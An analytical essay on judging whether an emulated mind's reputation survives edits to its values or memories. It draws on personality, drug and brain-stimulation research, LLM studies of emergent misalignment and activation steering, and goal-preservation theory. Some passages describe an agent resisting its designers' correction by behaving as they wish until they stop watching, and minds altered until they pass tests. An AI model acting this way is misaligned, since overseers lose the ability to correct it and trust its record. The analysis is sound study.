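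How well a record predicts conduct after a mood edit depends a lot on the range of moods it covers. Most people have good and bad months, so a counterparty can look at the months that resemble the new mood. If an edit holds a mind in a state it has never been in, such as unbroken cheerfulness, the record has no comparable months.

The effect of a change in values depends on why the mind behaved well. The bookkeeper may have kept honest accounts because it dislikes lying or because it feared losing future work. If the edit removes only the dislike, the fear remains, and the bank can still expect honesty wherever an auditor would catch a false entry. An edit that makes the bookkeeper care less about next year weakens the fear and leaves the dislike. The bank can't infer the motive from clean accounts alone, so it should look for occasions when the bookkeeper could have lied safely and didn't.

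A new appetite can also create a motive that the track record doesn't cover. For example, a bookkeeper who never wanted to gamble never had to resist stealing to pay for gambling.

### The drift that reputation already tolerates

Psychologists have measured how much personality changes over a lifetime. They usually describe it by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. The average level of each trait changed by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, where a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. Conscientiousness, which probably matters most in a bookkeeper, changed by 1.91 standard deviations in total between the ages of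 15 and 90, but much of the rise and fall cancelled out, so the average 90-year-old was only about 0.48 above the average 15-year-old. Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. They rated the Big Five as more stable than nearly everything else on the list, which the long-running surveys did not support.

Averages can hide large changes in individuals. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults over twelve years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 between people's earlier and later standing on each trait. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 73% to 80% of people who start above average on a trait are still above average at the end. Among medical students, *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found average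 correlations of about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six. Some of this apparent change is measurement error, so the real change is smaller. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. A record of punctuality may therefore go out of date sooner than a record of general conscientiousness.

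A counterparty can compare an edit with these figures. Lowering an emulated mind's conscientiousness by half a standard deviation would change that trait overnight by about as much as it changes in the average person between 15 and 90. Many people change that much within a decade or so, but after an edit even the mind's recent conduct is out of date.

### What a drug can do to a careful person

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that supply dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. These help patients move, but some patients develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, overeat or pursue sex in ways they can't control. The drugs are a useful comparison for edits because doctors prescribe them to change movement, but they can change conduct as well.

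The DOMINION study, the largest survey of the problem, covered more than 3,000 patients. Witt, Levin and colleagues (2024) report in a German clinical guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, that 14% of these patients had an impulse control disorder and that a third of those had more than one. The rate was about 17% among patients taking agonists and 7% among the rest. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, where the rate was 15.4% for those on agonists and 6.9% for those off them.

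Those rates describe patients at one moment. In a French study that Witt and colleagues cite, 46% of patients on agonists developed a disorder over five years. Some disorders appear long after treatment starts, so a counterparty who tested a patient in the first month and found nothing wrong would have learned little.

Patients on agonists may differ from other patients in ways unrelated to the drug, but people without Parkinson's show a similar pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of people with pituitary tumours, which doctors treat with the same class of drug. The odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.39 times as high among those taking it. Nearly all the studies had a serious risk of confounding, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The groups did not clearly differ, however,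 on a general questionnaire about impulsiveness. A counterparty who wants to know whether an edited mind has become reckless should therefore ask about particular acts, or preferably watch for them, instead of asking whether it feels impulsive.

Even so, most patients on agonists in these surveys had no disorder, and earlier character seems to have affected who developed one. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a study of 613 Spanish patients, found disorders more often in those who had been impulsive before the illness and in those on higher doses. Witt and colleagues also list a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol addiction as a risk factor. If an edit made a mind more impulsive, its record of prudence would probably be weaker evidence of how it would act, but still some evidence.

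Undoing the change does not reliably restore the old conduct. In one study that Witt and colleagues cite, every patient recovered after stopping the drug. In another, which followed 30 patients, up to half still had symptoms after one year and 30% after two. An emulation might likewise keep habits it formed while edited, even after the edit was reversed. Loading a state saved before the edit would remove those habits too.

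### The dispute over brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a small region of the brain. For Parkinson's disease this is often the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement. Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients scored lower on persistence, and their relatives reported that they thought ahead less. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, points out that Pham's patients rated their own forethought as unchanged.

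That disagreement also appears in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, a 2023 study of other patients. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians rated the patient's personality similarly. Afterward, caregivers and clinicians reported a significant worsening, while the patients' own ratings did not change significantly. Families saw more apathy and disinhibition than the patients did.

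Researchers still dispute how large the changes are and whether stimulation causes them. *Becoming more oneself?* cites two interview studies in which patients described no personality change. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that the field lacks randomised trials, and Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) still described the effect on personality as unclear in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. The causes are hard to separate because doctors often reduce dopamine drugs after the operation and the disease itself progresses. An Australian study covered in the review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* found that personality changes were most pronounced in advanced disease. Stimulation returned some patients to who they had been before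 the illness. Witt and colleagues recommend stimulating the subthalamic nucleus as a treatment for impulse control disorders in suitable patients.

The evidence shows that some patients change in ways their families notice, but it is too thin to establish how much a typical patient changes, or in which direction. The evidence about whom to ask is stronger. Patients with impulse control disorders often feel no distress and may enjoy the behaviour, so Witt and colleagues recommend getting an account from somebody else. A bank that asks only the bookkeeper whether an edit changed it could get a sincere but wrong answer.

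### Narrow changes to language models

Engineers can alter a language model and test it thousands of times, so they can measure side effects much more fully than doctors can. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time.

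Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, so the flawed code was evidently not enough by itself to cause it. Perhaps the training taught the model to act like somebody who would slip a flaw into a stranger's program and would behave badly in other ways too. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. They think shared internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour at once, but they regard the cause as an open question.

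In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is uneven. A retrained model's harmlessness score could range from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. When they retrained models on real chemistry answers from an online forum, the most downvoted answers did more damage, but even the most upvoted ones caused some broad misalignment. An editor with good intentions and good training material may therefore still change more of a model's conduct than intended.

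A narrow test can miss the damage too. Some of Betley and colleagues' models seemed fine when asked ordinary questions but gave harmful answers when the answers had to be formatted like Python code. After an edit, a counterparty should include tests that resemble the situation the edit was for.

Other researchers adjust traits directly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find a persona vector, researchers average a model's internal activity over answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average over answers that don't. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the three traits tested rose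 and fell steadily with the size of the adjustment.

Not every trait is so easy to change. Zeng and colleagues tried to strengthen 53 traits in two models. Traits that training had already made strong, such as empathy and trustworthiness, barely increased, partly because they had little room to rise. The largest gains were in exaggeration, making things up and flattery.

Changing one trait usually changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, adjusted behaviours one at a time in three small models and measured 66 others each time. On average, between 22 and 33 of them changed significantly, depending on the model. A typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random adjustment of the same kind. Some effects were not symmetrical. In one model, increasing thoroughness also increased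 readiness to admit uncertainty, but increasing that readiness reduced thoroughness. Without making the adjustment, Ong and colleagues could correctly predict 68% to 78% of the time whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. How similar two behaviours looked inside the model explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. If emulations worked the same way, an editor's assurance that a change "has nothing to do with honesty" would be weak evidence that honesty was unaffected.

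Some links are less surprising. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the directions for nervousness and carelessness overlap, probably because the two often appear together in training text.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using persona vectors to suppress unwanted traits that training has introduced. A model repaired this way can score higher on one test than it did before that training and still misbehave elsewhere. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it back toward honesty raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. But on other questions it still gave misaligned answers 21% to 24% of the time, compared with none before the training.

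### What carries over to an emulated brain

The Parkinson's evidence is the more direct guide. An emulation detailed enough to reproduce a person would include the circuits that dopamine acts on, so an edit that strengthened dopamine's effect should change conduct in roughly the way a dopamine agonist does. The rates found in these studies may not carry over, because the patients already had a disease of the dopamine system and a drug reaches the whole brain, whereas an editor could choose which circuits to alter.

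The evidence from language models is weaker. Much of a model's good behaviour comes from a late stage of training, and more training may displace it more easily than an edit could displace habits somebody has had since childhood. Nobody knows whether a human brain stores honesty or patience in anything like a persona vector. A third of the other traits were disturbed in a small language model, but that is no reason to expect a brain edit to disturb the same share of a person's traits. The experiments still show that a narrow change to a complicated learned system can have broad effects, which is enough reason to check for them.

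Emulations would also allow much better tests than patients do. An operator could start two copies from the same saved state, edit one and give both the same work. No worsening disease or change of medicine would confuse the comparison. Some impulse control disorders take years to appear, but the operator could run the copies faster. At 1,000 times human speed, five subjective years would take less than two days, though two people would still go through five years of testing. The counterparty would still have to trust whoever ran the test, and the copies might behave better if they knew they were being tested.

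### A working rule for known edits

A counterparty who learns of an edit should ask whether it affected the cause of the recorded conduct. If it clearly did not, that part of the record is still good evidence. If it clearly did, the counterparty should trust the mind no more than a stranger in that respect, and less than a stranger if the edit was designed to make it less reliable.

Most edits will fall somewhere in between, because nobody will know all their side effects. If there is a chance *d* that an edit made a reliable mind unreliable, the counterparty multiplies their trust level by 1 − *d* once, just as they would for a hidden edit. For example, if a mind has kept ten promises and has a trust level of 0.90, a 10% chance of damage lowers trust to 0.81. Ignoring any further edits, it takes four more kept promises to return to 0.90. A 30% chance of damage lowers trust to 0.63, and recovery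 takes eight.

Those fresh promises have to test the conduct that the edit put in doubt. After the typing upgrade, the bank could check a few weeks of accounts and then carry on as before. If the charity has made the bookkeeper bolder, accurate accounts are largely irrelevant. The bank should put the bookkeeper in charge of a small sum that it could gamble with, and ask its colleagues how it behaves.

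## Judging whether a mind would edit itself or be edited by others

A counterparty who hears about an edit can retest the mind. They can't count the edits nobody reports, but they can estimate the rate of these hidden edits by asking who would want to make a reliable mind unreliable, and who would be able to. The mind might make such an edit itself.

### Why a mind might keep the values it has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives a reason for optimism in a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that the pill would lead him to kill. He would be content with the killing afterward, but he makes the choice with the values he has now. An emulated bookkeeper who cares about honest accounts should likewise turn down an edit that would make it less troubled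 by lying.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended this reasoning to any sufficiently intelligent system. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it, so the agent has a reason to preserve its goals, whatever they are. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem and shows that it holds only for some agents. In one version of the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step how to act in the world and what goals its next version will have. The paper gives the example of a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, the program can replace its goal of winning with one that any position satisfies perfectly.

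Suppose the program wins 60% of its games and values each game at 90% of the one before. By its present goal, playing on is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The rewrite is worth very little by that goal, because the later version will have no preference among moves. An agent that foresees this and judges the future by its present goal will leave the goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, it will only make changes that leave it no worse off by its original goals, so it might still edit itself to run faster.

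Agents that plan differently lack this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a "hedonistic" agent that judges each future by the goals it will have by then. It values the rewrite at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible score, and goes ahead. An "ignorant" agent uses its present goals but assumes it will behave the same way whatever it changes about itself. It therefore sees no difference between rewriting its goals and leaving them alone, and could ruin them by accident. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need that assumption, since their far-sighted agent stays safe even if it makes pointless changes.

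The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, that nobody else can change its goals, and that the rest of the world can't react to the change itself. All of these assumptions could fail for an emulation.

Even where the theorem holds, it gives the mind a reason to preserve what it cares about, which may not be what the counterparty cares about. A bookkeeper might value honesty but care far more about its daughter's safety. If becoming a better liar would keep her safe, the edit could serve its present values. Goal preservation also gives a dishonest mind a reason to stay dishonest, which gives some support to the earlier assumption that unreliable minds don't become reliable again.

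### Wanting to be different

Plenty of people would like to change what they want, such as smokers who wish they didn't crave cigarettes and shy people who wish they enjoyed parties. Such changes are consistent with Gandhi's reasoning, since they count as improvements by the person's present values. Many would be harmless to a counterparty, and some would help, such as a careless bookkeeper becoming more careful.

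The worrying edits are those that relieve a painful scruple. Suppose the bookkeeper once reported a colleague for a small theft, the colleague lost everything, and the bookkeeper can't stop thinking about it. The bookkeeper might sincerely want its conscience to trouble it less. Few people are as extreme as the hedonistic chess program, but most give some weight to how content they will feel later, and an edit could make them content overnight.

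Copying creates another motive for editing. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers a mind that cares only about its own future selves. If it makes two copies, each inherits this selfishness but applies it to itself and its own successors. The original cares about both copies equally, so it would prefer them to care about each other and has a reason to give them values that differ from its own. Whether this is good for a counterparty depends on the job, since copies devoted to each other may work well together but may also cover up each other's thefts.

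Even a mind that would refuse a large change may accept it in instalments. In the essayist Scott Alexander's variation on the Gandhi story, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. After five pills, he has only 95% of his original reluctance, and he minds losing a little more of it slightly less. If every version is comfortable with a successor 5% more murderous than itself, Gandhi ends up as a killer, which the original would never have agreed to. If each round removes 5% of the remaining reluctance, about half of the original amount is left after fourteen rounds and about a tenth after forty-five.

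The far-sighted agent in the theorem would avoid this trap. In deciding whether to take the first pill, it would consider everything its later versions would do, including the pills they would accept. It would refuse the first pill unless it could stop them from taking more, perhaps with a promise that binds a later self. People are seldom that far-sighted, and I would not expect an emulated person to be either, so a counterparty should worry about a history of small self-edits in the same direction, even if each one looks trivial. As a safeguard that Gandhi lacked, the operator could restart a copy saved before the first edit, show it what the mind has become, and ask whether it approves.

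A mind can also change its values while trying to change something else. Evidence from dopamine drugs and language models suggests that narrow changes can have broad effects. A mind that doesn't know about a side effect is in the same position as the ignorant agent. Even if each edit has only a 1% chance of making a reliable mind unreliable, fifty edits have about a 40% chance of doing so.

### Edits that competition forces

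A mind may have to take such risks to cover its running costs, even if it would rather not. Shulman argues that if emulations are cheap to copy, people will keep making more until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Suppose an ordinary mind earns 100 a day and spends nearly all of it renting its hardware. If an edit lets rivals earn 110, they can bid the rent up to 105, and the unedited mind can no longer pay. Shulman concludes that competition could force emulations to widely adopt edits that make them more productive, even edits that raise the risk of insanity or changed values.

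Shulman also describes how operators would find these alterations. They could give thousands or millions of copies changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences, keep the few copies that work better, and delete the rest. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave copies impaired or mentally ill. That failure rate would not deter an operator who can easily delete the failed copies. But the surviving copies would have been selected for productivity, so their survival would not show that they are honest.

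The same methods could make minds more trustworthy. Shulman imagines operators testing copies in staged situations, inspecting their software directly, and choosing a saved state with the loyalties they want. They could then run fresh copies of that state for short periods and delete each one before its values had time to change. If customers can recognise a mind produced this way and will pay extra for it, competition also favours reliability. But the operator benefits from extra speed within the first week, whereas a change in values may not show until the mind has a chance to steal something valuable, and customers bear much of that loss.

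Firms could also keep edits secret because of competition. Shulman expects that firms paying for these experiments will need ways to stop others from copying the results. A firm might therefore refuse to tell the bank what it changed in the bookkeeper, even if it had nothing shameful to hide.

Shulman's argument is theoretical and assumes an unregulated market with wages near the cost of survival. The first emulations would probably be scarce and well paid, so they could afford to turn down a risky upgrade. Regulation could also protect them, though Shulman doubts that it would last if emulation economies doubled every few weeks and countries without such rules pulled ahead. The pressure to accept such upgrades is therefore likely to grow as copies get cheaper.

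### Owners and intruders

The arguments about what a mind wants don't apply if somebody else makes the edit. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from a blend of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, so she has no single human original. To try to make her safe, the company's engineers put her in simulated situations without telling her. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory of it, adjust her brain and test her again. They sometimes let her believe she has escaped. This goes on for about 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years.

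By the end, Emma holds her new values deeply and they feel like her own. The engineers have also given her a strong aversion to thinking about her values and limited her ability to change them. Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to argue that making such a mind safe could easily wrong it, not to forecast what will happen. They list ten wrongs, including brainwashing, deception and confinement.

If a counterparty asked, Emma would sincerely say that nobody had tampered with her values. If the engineers had made her enjoy being edited, she would consent to the next edit. Her test results would also be weaker evidence than they look, because the engineers changed her until she passed. Tests that the engineers had never used would show more about how she behaves outside the laboratory.

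Edits like these could make Emma very reliable, but a counterparty needs to know whom she would be reliable for, because the company also prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes. A bank that hires an edition loyal to the company might get perfect accounts until the bank and the company have a dispute. Preventing Emma from editing herself removes one source of hidden edits, but the company can still make as many as it likes.

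The threat of an edit can distort a mind's record even if nobody makes the edit. Everitt and colleagues note that their far-sighted agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals. If it can't resist openly, it can behave as its designers want until they stop watching. Bradley and Saad compare this to a prisoner who follows the rules without sharing the prison's aims. An emulated bookkeeper whose owner edits workers who disappoint may therefore keep excellent accounts to protect values the owner would dislike. Its conduct under that threat is weak evidence of how it would behave once the threat was gone.

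Intruders have simpler motives. An attack that costs 50,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of success is profitable on average if the thief can steal more than 500,000. The charity's bookkeeper may have gone nine years without an intrusion because the charity had little money. If the bank puts the same mind in charge of a much larger fund, thieves will have a reason to edit it. The bank should estimate the hidden edit rate for the new job, since the rate in the old job may be far too low.

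### When a selfish mind would choose a conscience

Most of the motives so far make a record less reliable, but some edits would make a mind more trustworthy, and even a selfish mind might want one. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asks whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. A blush may expose a lie, but Frank argues that being known to blush can be a great advantage in jobs that require trust.

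*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a detailed Japanese review of Frank's paper, works through the model. Two people can form a joint venture in which neither can catch or punish the other for cheating. With evenly spaced payoffs, two honest partners get 3 each and two cheats get 2 each. If only one partner cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the honest partner gets 1. Anyone who doesn't want the risk can choose a limited arrangement that needs no trust and pays 2.

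If everybody can see who has a conscience, honest people form ventures with each other and get 3, while cheats are left with each other and get 2. A selfish person who could choose would then choose a conscience. If nobody can see it, people in joint ventures meet partners at random. When a share *h* of those partners is honest, an honest person averages 3*h* + 1(1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*, and a cheat averages 4*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 2*h*. An honest person always averages 1 less than a cheat, so a selfish person would not choose a conscience.

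Most real checks are somewhere in between. For simplicity, suppose all possible partners are honest and check a mind before joining it. They form the joint venture if the mind passes and choose the limited arrangement if it fails. If the check is right with probability *a*, a mind with a conscience averages 3*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + *a*. A mind without one passes only when the check is wrong, so it averages 4(1 − *a*) + 2*a* = 4 − 2*a*.

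| Chance that the check is right | Average with a conscience | Average without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 67% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With these payoffs, the conscience is worth having once the check is right more than two-thirds of the time. By editing itself to be honest, a selfish mind would gain 0.4 per venture if the check were right 80% of the time, but lose 0.2 if it were right 60% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such an edit, because it assumes the world can't react to the edit itself, and here partners do react.

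Frank's model is about people, who can't choose their consciences as directly as an emulation might be able to. In the model, evolution favours whichever type does better, and blushes, voices and expressions reveal character. An emulation's face would be a poor guide to its character, because software would draw the face and somebody could remove the blush without removing the dishonesty. Partners would need some other way to check whether an emulation was honest.

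*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a deeper objection to Frank's account of emotions, which is that it depends on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation. In Gauthier's view, a rational agent adopts a disposition to cooperate and sticks to it even when cheating would benefit it more. The article calls the criticism of this idea "devastating". The obvious difficulty is that an agent who still wants to cheat when the moment comes has no reason to hold back. This matters less for an emulation that can edit its values, because after the edit it would no longer want to cheat.

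A selfish mind could still try to add a conscience, pass the check, sign the contract and then return to its old self. Once it had the conscience, though, it would probably refuse to remove it, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It would therefore have to arrange the reversal beforehand, perhaps by paying an operator to reload an earlier saved state a month later. A counterparty should check the mind again after it has something to steal, and find out who holds its old saved states.

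Checking also tends to lapse when it has worked well. 鵜野's version of the model deducts 0.25 from a person's payoff for inspecting a partner. An honest person who inspects and finds an honest partner gets 2.75. One who doesn't inspect averages 1 + 2*h*, which is more than 2.75 once the honest share of the population, *h*, exceeds 87.5%. At that point nobody inspects, cheats do better, and their numbers grow until inspection is worthwhile again. In 鵜野's approximate calculation, the population settles with between 50% and 60% of people honest. The exact share depends on invented payoffs, but the pattern suggests that counterparties who stop checking because emulations have been honest lately may encourage cheating.

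### Turning motives into an estimate

A counterparty can combine these motives by listing the ways an edit might happen. For each way, they multiply three numbers: the edits expected per period, the chance that an edit would make a reliable mind unreliable, and the chance that they would not hear about it. These products add up to roughly the hidden edit rate. The figures below are invented and describe a bookkeeper that makes one important promise a month.

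| Source of edits | Edits per month | Chance of damage | Chance the bank doesn't hear | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mind changes its own values | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.0018 |
| Upgrades for work | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| The owner changes its temperament | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0080 |
| An intruder edits it | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.0016 |

These add up to about 0.016, well below the limit of just under 0.05 for the earlier deal that could gain 5 or lose 100. If competition pushes the owner to upgrade the bookkeeper twice a week instead of once every two months, the second row alone rises to about 0.09 and the deal is no longer worth taking. If the owner then told the bank about nine out of every ten upgrades, that row would fall to about 0.017 and the total to about 0.029. The bank would still have to allow for the upgrades it heard about, but it would know when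 to retest.

The guesses in the first row should be lower for a mind that has turned down well-paid edits to its character, or has been honest when it could have lied safely. They should be higher for a mind that often complains that its scruples make it miserable, or has already edited itself several times in the same direction. A mind that becomes distressed whenever somebody asks about its values may have had an owner like Emma's, so the bank should ask about the owner too.

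For upgrades, the bank should look at how close the owner is to going out of business, how often it upgrades its workers, and whether it tests each upgrade on copies long enough to notice slow changes. An owner who has to compensate clients if the bookkeeper is dishonest has a better reason to be careful than one who only rents out the bookkeeper's time. Regularly restarting the bookkeeper from a well-tested saved state should lower the estimate, provided nobody can quietly replace that state, since one edit to it would affect every later copy.

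The owner's interests matter most when they conflict with the bank's. If the owner also works for the bank's competitors, or won't say what it has changed, the figure in the third row should go up. The figure in the last row depends on what the mind controls and how many people can access its files. It should go up before the bank hands over the larger fund, because a thief who has heard about the appointment may act before the bookkeeper starts work.

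## Weighing a record when memories can be erased or planted

Editing a mind's memory can make its record harder to use, even if the mind stays as honest and skilled as before. Suppose in its sixth year the charity's bookkeeper secretly sold the donor list, and somebody later erased its memory of the sale. When the bank asks whether it has ever betrayed an employer, the bookkeeper sincerely says no.

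Memory supports a reputation in at least four ways, and the most obvious is testimony. An emulated bookkeeper is often the only witness to its own work, so erasing its memory of a sale may remove the only evidence that the sale happened. A planted memory could lead an innocent mind to confess, or to vouch for a colleague it has never met.

Punishment also relies on memory to teach a lesson. If the bookkeeper can't remember that the charity fined it, it will find the next offer about as tempting as the last. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation requires memory, both in the party with the reputation and in the people around it, and they doubt that software agents with detachable memories can meet this requirement. A planted memory of a fine might deter theft, but a bookkeeper that remembers being fined for honest work could also conclude that it gains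 nothing by being honest.

Promises and relationships also depend on memory. A bookkeeper that has forgotten its promise never to work for a certain rival may break it unknowingly. A bookkeeper that met a fraudster yesterday may trust him because of a planted memory of a twenty-year friendship.

Finally, memory supports the claim that a particular mind committed an act. If the bookkeeper remembers making the sale, that is a reason to hold it responsible. Erasing the memory weakens that reason, and planting it in another copy could shift the blame to that copy, which did not make the sale.

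### Sincere denials

Better lie detection would not restore the bookkeeper's testimony. Suppose the bank can read its thoughts and always knows whether it is lying. Before the interview, the bank puts the chance that it once betrayed an employer at 10%. If a share *m* of guilty minds no longer remember what they did, those minds pass the interview along with all the innocent ones, so

chance of guilt after a sincere denial = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9).

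| Share of guilty minds that have forgotten | Chance of guilt after a sincere denial |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If every guilty mind has its memory erased, the interview is worthless, however good the lie detector is. Planted memories also make confessions less reliable. If every guilty mind confesses, but 5% of innocent ones have a planted memory of guilt, a sincere confession raises the chance of guilt only to about 69%.

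Saved states offer a partial remedy that human courts lack. Bourget and Whitehurst explain in *Amnesia and Crime* that a defendant's claimed memory loss is difficult to diagnose because it may come from brain disease, dissociation, psychosis or pretence. An operator could instead restart a copy of the bookkeeper from just after the alleged sale and question that copy. This works only if the right saved state exists and nobody has edited it, so whoever erased the bookkeeper's memory would want access to the archive too.

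### Erasing and planting memories in practice

An operator can erase an emulation's recent memories without knowing how memory works by doing a reset, which replaces the running emulation with a copy saved earlier. Planting a false memory can take almost as little knowledge. An operator could stage a meeting in a simulated office and let an emulated bookkeeper believe it was real. A careful questioner might notice either trick, because a reset to a week-old copy leaves the whole week missing, and a staged meeting may conflict with what other people remember. Removing one afternoon and leaving the rest intact would be much harder.

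Experiments on mice show how someone might begin to edit memories. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how the team planted a false fear. They used mice whose active brain cells made a light-sensitive protein unless the mice were eating food containing the drug doxycycline. The team took the mice off the drug and let them explore a harmless box, A. This labelled the cells active there in the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that helps tell places apart. The team then put the mice back on the drug and gave them electric shocks in a different box, B, while using light to switch on the cells labelled in box A.

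When the mice returned to box A, where they had never received a shock, they froze in fear. They froze little in an unfamiliar third box, so they had not become nervous everywhere. They also froze less in box B than mice that had received ordinary training there, which suggests that planting the false memory had interfered with the real one. Recalling either memory activated about 25% of the cells in the parts of the amygdala that the team examined, so an inspector could not have identified the false memory by counting active cells there.

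The method failed in a neighbouring brain region where far more cells respond to any one place. It also linked an existing memory to a real shock rather than creating a memory from nothing. An emulation's operator would have better tools, and might find the cells involved in a memory by comparing saved states from before and after the event. But planting a convincing memory of a whole afternoon would still be much harder than making a mouse afraid of a box.

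A memory that seems erased may also come back. Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026), in *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, taught fruit flies to avoid a smell by pairing it with shocks. A day later the flies no longer avoided it. Two or three reminders, with the smell but no shocks, brought the avoidance back, and reminders still worked after a week. The memory had persisted in cells that do not directly make a fly approach or avoid anything. Misleading reminders could produce false memories instead. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites a similar recovery in adult mice, in which stimulating the right cells brought back forgotten memories from infancy. An emulated bookkeeper edited to forget a sale might likewise pass every test of forgetting and then remember the sale when it sees the buyer's letterhead.

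In humans, suggestion alone can plant a memory. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews thirty years of such experiments. In the first, researchers gave 24 students four stories about their own childhoods, including an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. After two interviews, about 25% had adopted the invented story as a memory. In a 2023 replication with 123 people, the figure was 35%, though most of those memories were only partial. By their own account, only 14% of participants in the replication remembered the event, but another 52% believed it had happened.

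Researchers dispute these rates. A reanalysis of the replication found that about half of the people with supposed false memories described something that may have happened to them, such as getting lost somewhere else. It estimated that the true rate could be as low as 4%. Defenders of the original figure reply that genuine memories also lose details and absorb parts of other events. In another experiment, 70% of students seemed to remember committing a crime as teenagers, but other researchers put the figure at 26% to 30% after separating memories from mere beliefs.

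A counterparty should worry more about how such accounts sound to other people. Mock jurors who read the false accounts from the replication took them for real memories 39% of the time, so a planted memory may convince others more than it convinces the person who has it.

Weakening a real memory in humans has proved harder. Recalling a memory seems to make it briefly unstable, and researchers at the University of Amsterdam tried to exploit this with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. They taught volunteers to fear a signal that came before a shock, then gave them the drug around the time of a reminder. According to *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, the treatment eliminated the startle response in their early studies but left factual memory intact. An edit like that would worry a counterparty, because the bookkeeper could still describe its punishment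 perfectly but would no longer mind it.

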